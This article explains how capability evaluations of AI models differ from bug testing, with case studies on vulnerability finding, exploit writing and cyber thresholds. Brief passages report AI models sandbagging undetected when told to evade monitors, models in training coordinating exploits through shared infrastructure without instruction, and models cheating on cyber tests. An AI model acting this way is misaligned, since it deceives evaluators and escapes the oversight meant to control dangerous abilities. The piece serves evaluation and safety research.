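# Capability Evaluations of AI Models and How They Differ from Bug Testing

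## How a capability evaluation differs from a bug test

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do when testers set it up to perform at its best. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups all run these evaluations. Much of the work concerns abilities that could cause serious harm if misused, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding a novice through laboratory work with viruses. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers and regulators use the results to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, and organisations thinking of adopting a system use them to judge whether it can take over particular tasks.

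Capability evaluations and bug tests both give a computer system a task and record whether it succeeded. But a bug test checks a program against a statement of what it should do, so that its makers can find and fix the departures. Nobody has written such a statement for the abilities of a general AI model, and most of the differences between the two kinds of test come from its absence.

### What a bug test needs

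A bug test needs a specification (what the program should do), some inputs, and an oracle, which is a way to tell right output from wrong. For a program that squares numbers, the specification is that any input *i* produces the output *i*². The tester enters 7 and uses the oracle, here one line of arithmetic, to check that the program returns 49. Any other output, such as 48, would reveal a bug.

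*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), a survey of several decades of research, defines an oracle as a function D that takes a record of a test (what the tester did to the program and what the tester then observed) and returns true or false. The function is partial, meaning that it gives no verdict on some records. The survey also defines a hypothetical oracle G that always has the right answer. D is sound if D(*a*) implies G(*a*), so that everything it accepts is correct, and complete if G(*a*) implies D(*a*), so that it accepts everything correct. In general, an oracle cannot be both sound and complete.

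Most programs are harder to judge than the squaring program. Sometimes testers compare a new version with an old one they trust. Sometimes they rely on what the survey calls an implicit oracle, such as the rule that a crash is wrong whatever the program was for. Often a person reads the output and decides whether it is right, and Barr and colleagues note that practitioners don't often write specifications. Testers can still speak of a right answer, because whoever ordered the program knows roughly what they wanted from it.

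The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970, according to 2014 course slides from the University of Washington) that testing can be used to reveal bugs "but never to show their absence". A program that squares a thousand numbers correctly may still fail on the next one. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, however, that a tester can try every input if a function accepts only a finite set of them. This is rarely possible for sizable programs.

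### What an evaluator does without a specification

A model develops its abilities during training, and its developers learn about many of them afterwards. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) observes that the most advanced models display new abilities that their developers often did not foresee. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) adds that people can apply a general-purpose model in fields its developer never considered. A developer can still write down how a model should behave, and a check against that document would resemble a bug test. But no document specifies that the model should be able to find exactly seven flaws in a browser, so finding eight would not be a malfunction.

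Evaluators often have excellent oracles. In a capture-the-flag task, a security puzzle that the model solves by retrieving a hidden string, the evaluator can tell whether the model succeeded by checking the string. But the evaluator has nowhere to look up whether the model was supposed to be able to do the task.

Evaluators start by naming an ability and defining it closely enough to measure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asks them to define the ability precisely in advance and to state what the definition leaves out. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union. For dangerous abilities, the choice of what to test usually begins with a threat model, an account of who might do harm and by what steps. The Frontier Model Forum's report *Frontier Capability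 Assessments* describes how the AI developers in this association ask specialists which step now stops most would-be attackers, then test whether a model removes that obstacle. Nobody can observe skill at laboratory biology directly, so the evaluator has to build a task that a model could hardly complete without that skill.

Elicitation, which has little counterpart in bug testing, is the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's best performance through tools, instructions, time and repeated attempts. Performance depends heavily on the wording of the task, the scaffold (the software around the model that lets it use tools and take many steps) and the token budget (the amount of text the model may read and write during one attempt). The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as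 a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power spent on training would have.

Elicitation can also overstate a model's capability. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the instructions until the model does well on one set of questions may have found instructions that work only on those questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to tune on one part of the items and take the final score from another part, typically 20 to 30 per cent, that they did not look at while tuning.

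A capability score means little without a baseline. Ten per cent on a test may be weak or alarming, depending on how human experts or last year's model scored. For questions of harm, the most informative baseline is a person with ordinary tools, because it bears on marginal risk, which is what a model adds to the tools an actor already has. For example, a model that can recite a textbook adds little for somebody who owns the textbook. The U.S. AI Safety Institute limits its guidelines to this additional risk, and notes that some bad actors may already have tools that suit them better than an AI model would. Marginal risk also depends on the actor. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares an actor's existing money, staff and equipment to the rungs of a half-built ladder. A state laboratory and a lone novice are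 missing different rungs, so the same model helps them by different amounts.

### The two tests side by side

| | Bug test | Capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Does the program do what its makers specified? | What can the model do with good tools, clear instructions and enough time? |
| What counts as a failure | An output that departs from the specification | For the model, an unsolved task is a measurement and no defect; the test itself fails if a poor set-up caused the low score |
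| Who is disappointed by a high score | Nobody, if the tests were thorough | Whoever has to prevent misuse of the ability |
| What an incomplete test misses | Bugs, so the program looks sounder than it is | Abilities, so the model looks weaker, and therefore safer, than it is |
| What follows | The makers fix the bug and run the test again | Developers add safeguards or limit access, and defenders strengthen whatever the ability threatens |

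Bug tests and capability evaluations treat unreliable results differently. A bug tester would consider a program broken if it gave the right answer only once in twenty runs. If a model breaks into a test system once in twenty attempts, the evaluator records an ability, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. When a model fails repeatedly, the evaluator has to find out why. The model may have lacked the skill, but it may also have refused the request, misread the instructions or struggled with a faulty tool. The Frontier Model Forum urges evaluators to separate problems that a determined adversary could easily fix from real limits of the model.

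A high score may please the engineers who trained the model, but it gives their colleagues in charge of safety a new problem, particularly if the company has set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has promised to add safeguards. The incentives are worse than in bug testing, where a company can honestly get a clean report by fixing its program, because a company can get a low score for a dangerous ability by testing half-heartedly. Shevlane and colleagues also raised the possibility that a developer might train a model specifically to pass outside audits, and compared this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

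Dijkstra's remark also applies to abilities, since a test can show that a model has one, but it is very hard to show by testing that the model lacks one. With abilities, what goes untested also includes methods that nobody has invented yet. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that getting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. Shevlane and colleagues give this as an example of abilities that the research community had overlooked. People had learned to get more out of the same model. For this reason, some developers build in a margin for better techniques, or treat a result as valid only for a limited time.

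A programmer who finds a bug changes the code, and can keep the test to catch the bug if it returns. Nobody has an equally dependable way to remove an ability from a model, and often nobody would want to, because the knowledge that helps an attacker find a flaw also helps the owner repair it. Shevlane and colleagues include changes to training among the responses to a worrying result, but warn against superficial changes that lower the score without fixing the underlying problem. Much of the response therefore consists of safeguards around the model: refusal training, filters and access limits that keep it from using an ability for users who should not have it.

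### A flaw in a browser

A discovery from early 2026 involved both kinds of test. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude Opus 4.6 look for flaws in Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that after twenty minutes the model had identified a memory error in the part of the browser that runs the code of web pages. The error was a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use, and a zero-day, meaning that the software's makers did not yet know about it. In two weeks the work produced 112 reports, and Mozilla counted 22 of the findings as vulnerabilities, 14 of them of high severity.

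For Mozilla, this was a familiar kind of bug testing. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* says that the reports came with small test cases that let engineers reproduce each problem, and that the first fixes went in within hours. Some of the less serious findings were the kind that fuzzing already catches. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs to make it crash, so it relies on the implicit oracle that a crash is always wrong. The model also found classes of logic error that fuzzers had missed. Fuzzers can miss such errors because a program can reach a wrong result without crashing, and recognizing that the result is wrong requires understanding what the program was meant to do.

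Anthropic tested Claude on Firefox to learn about the model's abilities. Logan Graham, who heads the company's team for testing dangerous abilities, said in Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) that success on such a heavily examined browser would reveal "something substantial about where these capabilities are heading". The team chose Firefox because an earlier model was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a set of exercises in reproducing known vulnerabilities. They first tried the newer model on old Firefox flaws, and it reproduced a high percentage of them. But an evaluator has to know whether a model worked out a flaw or remembered it, and descriptions of the old flaws might have been in the training data, so the team did not know how far to trust the result. They then moved to the current version of Firefox and to flaws that nobody had reported.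 Mozilla had no reason to share the team's concern about training data, because a bug needs fixing however it was found.

The evaluators then went beyond what Mozilla needed. They gave the model the flaws it had found and had it try to write exploits, which are working inputs or programs that use a vulnerability. Several hundred runs, costing about $4,000, produced two exploits, which worked only in a test environment where the researchers had removed some of the browser's normal protections. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Axios that a single vulnerability, even a severe one, is not enough to hack Firefox.

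Mozilla shipped most of the fixes in Firefox 148, but the patched flaws were still useful for testing models. Anthropic reran the exploit experiment on them with a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, and this time got 181 working exploits. Repairing the browser had not changed what Claude models could do, and Firefox still had other vulnerabilities for them to find. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities from its first trial of the new model.

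Anthropic responded to its own result by restricting access to the model rather than issuing a patch. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's skill at exploits was one of the primary reasons for offering it through a restricted programme, Project Glasswing, instead of releasing it generally.

### Ability, inclination and safeguards

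Claude can write an exploit, but whether it would attack a system nobody had asked it to attack is a separate question about what it tends to do, which the research literature usually calls propensity. Whether the released product would give an exploit to a stranger who asked for one depends on the strength of its safeguards. Capability, propensity and safeguard strength can occur in any combination. CSIS observes that a model may obediently help a malicious user, which makes it dangerous even though it is behaving perfectly well by its own standards, while another may break rules in an effort to be helpful but pose no great danger.

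Researchers divide these categories differently. Shevlane and colleagues used two, dangerous capabilities and alignment, and put a model's resistance to malicious users under alignment. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now treats safeguard testing and propensity evaluation as separate kinds of work, each with its own methods. The finer division is useful because safeguards interfere with measuring ability, since a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who keep versions of a model with reduced safety restrictions solely for assessment, because a motivated attacker might also remove those restrictions. A high score from such a version is good evidence of the model's ability, but ordinary customers may not be able to get the same results from the released model.

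Inclination is the hardest of these to establish. Researchers can ask a model whether it objects to being shut down, but a "no" is little evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown. Partly for that reason, Shevlane and colleagues proposed the cautious rule of treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that its aims go wrong.

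### The first evaluations and the abilities they measure

Their May 2023 paper, a collaboration between researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres, was an early statement of the whole approach. It listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception and a model's ability to spread copies of itself. Few tests for these existed at the time. By July 2024 Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind could describe a working set in the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals* (Phuong, 2024). The set included capture-the-flag puzzles, conversations in which a model tried to persuade human participants, and tasks in self-proliferation, AI research and reasoning about its own situation. Phuong acknowledged that none was yet hard enough to mark the point at which drastic action would be justified. The talk also gave an early indication of how much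 elicitation affects scores. Most scores had risen by about 20 per cent between two successive Gemini models, and a few weeks of deliberate elicitation added roughly another 30.

Evaluators measure how well a model finds flaws in software because the same skill serves attackers and defenders, and because a computer can often check the result. The ease of checking also helps explain why models have improved quickly. CSIS points out that AI training favours skills that are easy to validate, such as coding. Breaking into a network is a separate ability, since an intruder who has found a flaw still has to choose a target, move between machines and avoid detection. A model might be good at finding flaws but fail at these later steps.

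Capability evaluations cover laboratory biology because a dangerous pathogen could do great harm, and scarce expertise is one of the things that now prevents it. Someone would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill to cause that harm, so evaluators don't only assess a model's answers. They also try to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it.

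The last is the ability of several AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) to work together, which tests of one model at a time can miss. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of one model that is good at ideas but bad at carrying them out, and another with the opposite strengths. Each fails its evaluation, but an adversary who combines them may succeed. Models can also work together without a human combining them. CSIS describes a 2026 episode in which OpenAI models in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits, though nobody had instructed them to conduct cyber operations.

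## What a test score can and cannot prove

Suppose a test's tasks have solutions, its tools work, and the model has no way to cheat. A model that solves one of the tasks can do that task under those conditions. If it fails, the evaluator learns only that it did not succeed with that scaffold, those instructions and that token budget. A score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, which may be a good deal higher.

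*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of how much more a model can do than a test score shows. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests in finding and exploiting software flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of the buffer overflows (flaws that let a program write data past the memory reserved for it). When other researchers gave the same model a new scaffold, Project Naptime, it exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. The first score accurately recorded the test result but underestimated the model's limit by a factor of twenty.

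Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". One lucky answer doesn't meet that standard. One failed item doesn't rule the capability out either. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls such a failure "an observation rather than a diagnosis".

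### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The same model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so evaluators often describe its ability on a task as a probability of success per attempt, *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.3, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 97 per cent.

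An evaluator usually knows the results and has to infer *p*. If a model fails ten times out of ten, setting (1 − *p*)¹⁰ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.26, so a model that succeeds on 26 per cent of attempts would produce ten straight failures about one time in twenty. By the usual convention, the evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 26 per cent. That is a weak assurance, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time is very useful to somebody who can keep trying. Similarly, if a model succeeds twelve times out of twelve, setting *p*¹² equal to 0.05 supports a rate above about 78 per cent, but the model could still fail one time in five.

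For longer runs of failures, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. To claim a success rate below 1 per cent, an evaluator needs about 300 failures in a row, which takes a long time if each attempt lasts hours.

These limits account only for chance variation within one set-up. A thousand more runs of GPT-4 Turbo with the old scaffold would have made the 5 per cent figure more precise, but nobody could have predicted the 71 per cent from them. The limits also don't apply to different tasks. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that scores 60 per cent on a standard set of security questions will probably score about the same on other questions from that set, but real attacks don't come from a standard set.

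An average score over several tasks doesn't show how often a model solves each one. A model might score 30 per cent on ten tasks because it solves each of them three times in ten, or because it always solves three and never solves the other seven. With ten attempts at each task, it would solve about 97 per cent of them at least once in the first case, but still only 30 per cent in the second. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore sorts tasks by their individual success rates, separating those a model solves reliably from those it has practically no chance of solving. Repeated attempts mostly help with the tasks in between.

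Whether the average or the best of many attempts matters depends on the consequences of a failure and whether the user can recognise a success. Somebody looking for software flaws on their own computer can discard 99 failed attempts and easily recognise a working exploit, so one success in a hundred may be enough. An intruder in a live network can tolerate fewer failures, because a failed attempt may set off an alarm. A novice in a laboratory may not be able to tell one good answer from nine bad ones, and so needs a model that is usually right.

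A model can score quite differently depending on whether a test counts the tasks it solves at least once or its average success rate. In tests by the security company Irregular, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model solved nine of ten long attack tasks at least once, but its average success rate was 59 per cent. For safeguards, more attempts make failure more likely. In one of OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's refusals), the model passes only if it withstands every attack in a series. A model that resists each attack 99 per cent of the time would have only a 37 per cent chance of withstanding a hundred independent ones.

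### From a score to a risk

A high score does not by itself show that a model will cause harm. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 48.5 per cent for Beam, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, on a set of questions about routine laboratory knowledge. According to the biosecurity group SecureBio, the median expert biologist scored below 33 per cent on questions in their own field. To conclude from this that Beam makes a biological attack more likely, one has to accept three premises.

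One assumption behind a test score is that the questions are a good proxy for the ability being tested. Reflection says that the score does not show whether a model can complete a laboratory workflow.

The ability must also be useful to a particular person, who must lack it, get the model to help, and be able to act on the answer. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, separates what a model knows, how well it resists harmful requests, and how harmful its answers are when it complies. Measuring knowledge alone overstates the risk, since the model may refuse to help. A high refusal rate can understate the risk if considered alone, because the few answers that get through may be the dangerous ones.

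Finally, somebody has to want to cause the harm, obtain materials and equipment, and get past any defences. The capability test provides no information about any of this.

A reader who is 80 per cent sure of each of three premises, given the ones before it, should be only about 51 per cent sure of the conclusion (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). This is a reason not to read a quiz score as a forecast of attacks. Because the conclusion depends on all three premises, a developer can also argue for safety by making just one of them reliably false.

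Reflection focuses on usefulness. It rated Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited", based on how much risk Beam adds beyond similar models that people can already download. If those models had already raised the risk, another model could get the same rating even though people were not safe.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that many developers base their thresholds on capability scores alone and so skip most of these steps. They propose Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities, with separate entries for factors such as an attacker's skill and the strength of the defences. An evaluation result changes one entry, which updates the estimate of harm. The numbers would often be rough guesses, but a critic could at least see which guess to dispute.

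### Must an ability show up in tests before it can do harm?

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long used safety cases, while OpenAI is still working towards them, according to its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Barnett and Thiergart find that safety cases for AI often rest on two premises about capability tests. One is that a model probably cannot cause harm with an ability it does not show in tests.

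When the concern is misuse, a model's failure on a thorough test can be good evidence that attackers will fail too, because they can use only the capabilities they manage to bring out. Evaluators can work with a version that rarely refuses, train it further on the dangerous task and give it the best available scaffold. If they still fail, an amateur with the public version will probably do no better. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, likewise aims for its tests to approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model could extract.

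Companies relied on this reasoning for years. In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted a prediction by the evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". He was about right in cybersecurity, since in February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as highly capable in that field. But the argument is still used in other fields. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need the company's strictest biology rating, because the model scored below the chosen thresholds on all four relevant tests.

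An attacker may be better than the evaluators at drawing out a model's capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a state. If the weights leak or the developer publishes them, attackers can retrain the model as the evaluators did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework only 50 per cent on this point, because it listed elicitation methods without linking them to what real attackers might try.

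Attackers also have more time than evaluators, and may find better techniques after testing ends, as researchers did with GPT-3. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task might learn the missing pieces from material it reads while working on it. And evaluators can't report on an ability they never thought to test.

The premise is weakest for a model that might act on its own, because such a model could use abilities that no human had managed to bring out, or fail a test on purpose. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) concludes that behavioural tests cannot set an upper bound on a model's ability unless the model cooperates. This concern has some experimental support. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. Because the testers had told it to do this, the result does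 not show that Astra is inclined to underperform.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests cannot establish upper bounds on a model's abilities. They are right as a matter of logic, but a failure can still be evidence that the model lacks an ability. An evaluator might think a model is equally likely to have an ability or lack it. If the elicitation would reveal the ability nine times out of ten, a failure lowers the evaluator's estimate that the model has it from 50 per cent to about 9. If the elicitation would work only half the time, the estimate falls to 33 per cent. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how good the elicitation was, and Barnett and Thiergart say no principled method exists for measuring that.

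### Do weaker abilities come first?

Safety cases also depend on the assumption that weaker forms of an ability appear before dangerous ones. Developers test at intervals, and a model keeps improving between tests. If a warning sign always appears well before the danger, they can continue development until they see that sign. Early frameworks from Anthropic and Google DeepMind explicitly relied on this gap, sometimes called a safety buffer.

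The idea is plausible because hard tasks often contain easier ones. A model that can find and exploit an unknown flaw can presumably also exploit one that somebody has described to it. OpenAI's experience fits this pattern, since its models reached the lower of its two cybersecurity thresholds about six months before the company suspected that one had reached the higher.

The gap between a warning sign and the dangerous ability can be shorter than the interval between tests, so the ability can arrive before anyone tests again. Barnett and Thiergart also describe how the two could appear together, if a single advance produced both. In a small-scale example, GPT-4 Turbo's scores on buffer overflows rose from 5 per cent to 100 without any new training, so a developer who watched only for larger models would have had no warning.

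A warning also has to come early enough to act on. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the higher threshold. In mid-August 2026, when a model was already suspected of having reached that threshold, the company still described the update as future work.

If the concern is misuse, finding a dangerous ability after training may be tolerable, because the developer can still keep the model from the public. Withholding release doesn't help if the danger comes from the model's own actions. The model could do damage during training or while the company's staff are using it, so the premise has to hold before the model is finished.

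### Astra and the Critical threshold

Developers use capability thresholds to turn these arguments into decisions about safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level has abilities that could create a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development.

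In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find zero-days of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish. In 2025, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the High level as vague-sounding and the Critical level as extremely high. Some developers have been more exact. Jackson and colleagues cite the company Magic, whose policy includes a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days.

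An automated test score that reaches a set mark, called an indicative threshold, suggests that a model may have reached one of OpenAI's capability levels, but no single score is enough to decide this. An internal advisory group reviews the results, can ask for deeper investigation, and weighs all the evidence before making a recommendation to the company's leaders. The framework treats the capability found in any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

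On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was at the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the model met the threshold for that level. The first statement means that, given everything testers knew, it remained plausible that the model's ability was at or above the threshold. The second means that testers had demonstrated ability at or above it.

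OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical because it could no longer make a convincing case that Astra lacked the capability. This did not require seeing Astra break into even one well-protected system. The announcement cites a few days of internal evaluations and expert judgement. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would apply to almost any model, since testing never gives a firm *U*. In practice, it means that the possibility has become too likely to ignore.

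Weak evidence was enough to justify precautions because waiting for better evidence could have allowed harm. OpenAI immediately tightened isolation and network access, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work with the model that did not meet the new rules. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still said only that Astra "may meet" the threshold, and a significant number of tasks remained on hold.

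OpenAI needed a demonstration to say "has reached". A perfect score on a public test could not provide one, because the test used known vulnerabilities, which Astra might have seen in training, and the definition concerns unknown ones. OpenAI therefore ran trials closer to the definition, in which Astra had to find new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system without ideas from the experts supervising it. Astra produced working exploits for both. The first browser exploit worked on a build that lacked some of the usual protections, so OpenAI had Astra adapt it to the official release, and Astra succeeded.

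This shows that Astra can do such things, and later failures elsewhere don't change that. It does not quite establish the "many" in the definition. Irregular also saw Astra exploit zero-days in several kinds of product, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra's failures in Irregular's tests don't prove inability, for the reasons above, but they also don't help show that it can defeat many well-protected systems. OpenAI had to extrapolate from the successes, as its framework allows, so the designation is not a measurement in the way that a count of solved tasks is.

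Astra's biology rating remains closer to "cannot rule out". The model passed the indicative thresholds for the High level on three of four tests, but it passed one of those three only after OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which raised its score from 63 to 90 per cent. The expert mark was 80. The 90 per cent is an upper limit for that run only, and better elicitation might still raise it. OpenAI treats the model as High as a precaution and says laboratory trials with people may change its conclusion.

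## Question sets and short tasks with known answers

The cheapest capability evaluations use tasks whose answers the evaluator already knows. If the answer is a letter or a string of characters, a program compares the model's reply with the key. If it is a paragraph, an expert writes a guide listing what a good reply must contain, and another language model usually marks the reply against it. The evaluator can give the same tasks to every new model and compare the scores directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run tests like these since 2023, and they supply much of the public evidence on how fast models are improving at cybersecurity and how models compare with trained biologists.

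### Capture-the-flag suites

Capture-the-flag tasks come from competitions in which teams of people race to solve them. To test a model, the evaluator hides a secret string, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness in a small system and gives the model tools. The tasks require skills such as cryptography, attacking websites, and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions by taking it apart). A model is very unlikely to guess the string, so retrieving it is good evidence that the model exploited the weakness. However, AISI's *Blog* reports some cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations.

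Cybench, a widely used public suite, has 40 such tasks. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, ran it in a guided mode, which breaks each task into smaller questions, each with its own answer. Amazon's model improved on its predecessors by 7.5 per cent, or about three tasks, mostly easy ones. The smaller questions show how far a model got before it failed, which the final answer alone would not. On one task, the model identified the flaw and worked out how the program's memory was laid out, but could not turn this into a working exploit.

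AISI's own suite had 96 tasks in July 2026. To compare new models with old ones, the institute uses 70 of them, which AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* divides by the experience a person would typically need:

| Tier | Experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, but little security work | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
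| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models solved fewer than 9 per cent of apprentice tasks in late 2023 and about half two years later. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, and in March 2026 AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described success at that level as occasional. The following month, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a 73 per cent success rate on expert tasks for Anthropic's new model. The tier is small, so the exact percentage means little (with eight tasks, each one is worth 12.5 points), but a rise from zero to 73 per cent in a year is too large to be explained by luck on one or two tasks.

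In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) ruled out remembered solutions by entering OpenAI's GPT-5 in three live competitions with newly written puzzles. In the hardest competition, it came 25th of the 368 teams that solved at least one puzzle, one place behind the team then ranked third in the world and one ahead of the team ranked seventh. The researchers gave the model some help by pasting in the puzzles and showing it the error message when a solution failed. Its speed is hard to compare with that of people. GPT-5 solved one cryptography puzzle in 35 minutes, while the median time for the human teams that solved it was nearly six hours, but that time was counted from when the organisers published the puzzle, and the teams may have spent much of it sleeping or working on other puzzles.

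By spring 2026 AISI's suite was close to saturation, where the best models score so high that a test no longer separates them. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Developers have moved on to harder tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists four cyber capability tests, including one on a version of the Firefox browser, and Cybench is not among them.

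A saturated suite can still be useful for testing weaker models. In July 2026 AISI gave its 70 tasks to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and found that the model did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The comparison is informative because every model had the same tasks and token budget, and five attempts at each task. It was also cheap, costing about $15 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6 for GLM-5.2 at list prices, on tasks that both models always solved.

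High scores on these suites are weaker evidence of how a model would perform in a real attack. The designer of a capture-the-flag task plants a weakness to be found, and nobody is monitoring the system or trying to remove the intruder. AISI points out that even its expert tasks test skills in isolation, while a real attack may require dozens of steps across many machines, so it also builds simulated networks.

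### How evaluators calculate a time horizon

A percentage score depends on the tasks in the suite, so 60 per cent on one suite may be harder to achieve than 80 per cent on another. Evaluators can avoid this problem by measuring difficulty in human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. AISI took the method from METR, a research non-profit that applies it to software engineering.

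The evaluator first finds a human time for each task, either by timing experts or by having them estimate it. The model then attempts each task several times within a fixed token budget, and the evaluator records how often it succeeds. Success usually becomes less frequent as the human time increases, and the evaluator fits a curve to this decline. The usual choice is a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0:

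*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *k* sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. Written with logarithms, as in statistics textbooks, the formula is 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(ln *t* − ln *h*))). A computer searches for the values of *h* and *k* that best match the recorded successes and failures.

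Suppose that for some invented model the best fit is *h* = 120 minutes and *k* = 1. The curve then gives these chances of success:

| Human time for the task | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

The 80 per cent horizon is therefore 30 minutes. Setting *p* to 0.8 makes (*t*/*h*)^*k* equal to one quarter, and solving for *t* gives the horizon directly. The result depends heavily on the steepness, *k*. With the same 50 per cent horizon of two hours, the 80 per cent horizon would be an hour if *k* were 2, and only seven and a half minutes if *k* were 0.5.

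AISI mostly reports the 80 per cent figure. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). This means the model would succeed four times in five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble those in AISI's suite. It doesn't mean that the model works for 16 minutes, or that it can do everything an expert does in that time, because models fail at some tasks that people finish quickly. They also easily finish some that people find hard.

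The method stops working when a model solves nearly every task. Failures on long tasks are needed to locate where the curve falls, and without them a horizon of 20 hours fits the data about as well as one of 200. AISI used a penalised fit for its most recent estimates, which keeps the estimated horizon finite but can't provide the information those failures would have given.

### How fast the horizon has grown

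In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when reasoning models (trained to work through a problem step by step before answering) appeared. A one-hour horizon would grow to about 2.8 hours in a year at the earlier rate and about 5.9 hours at the revised one.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. In May, AISI said it was unclear whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

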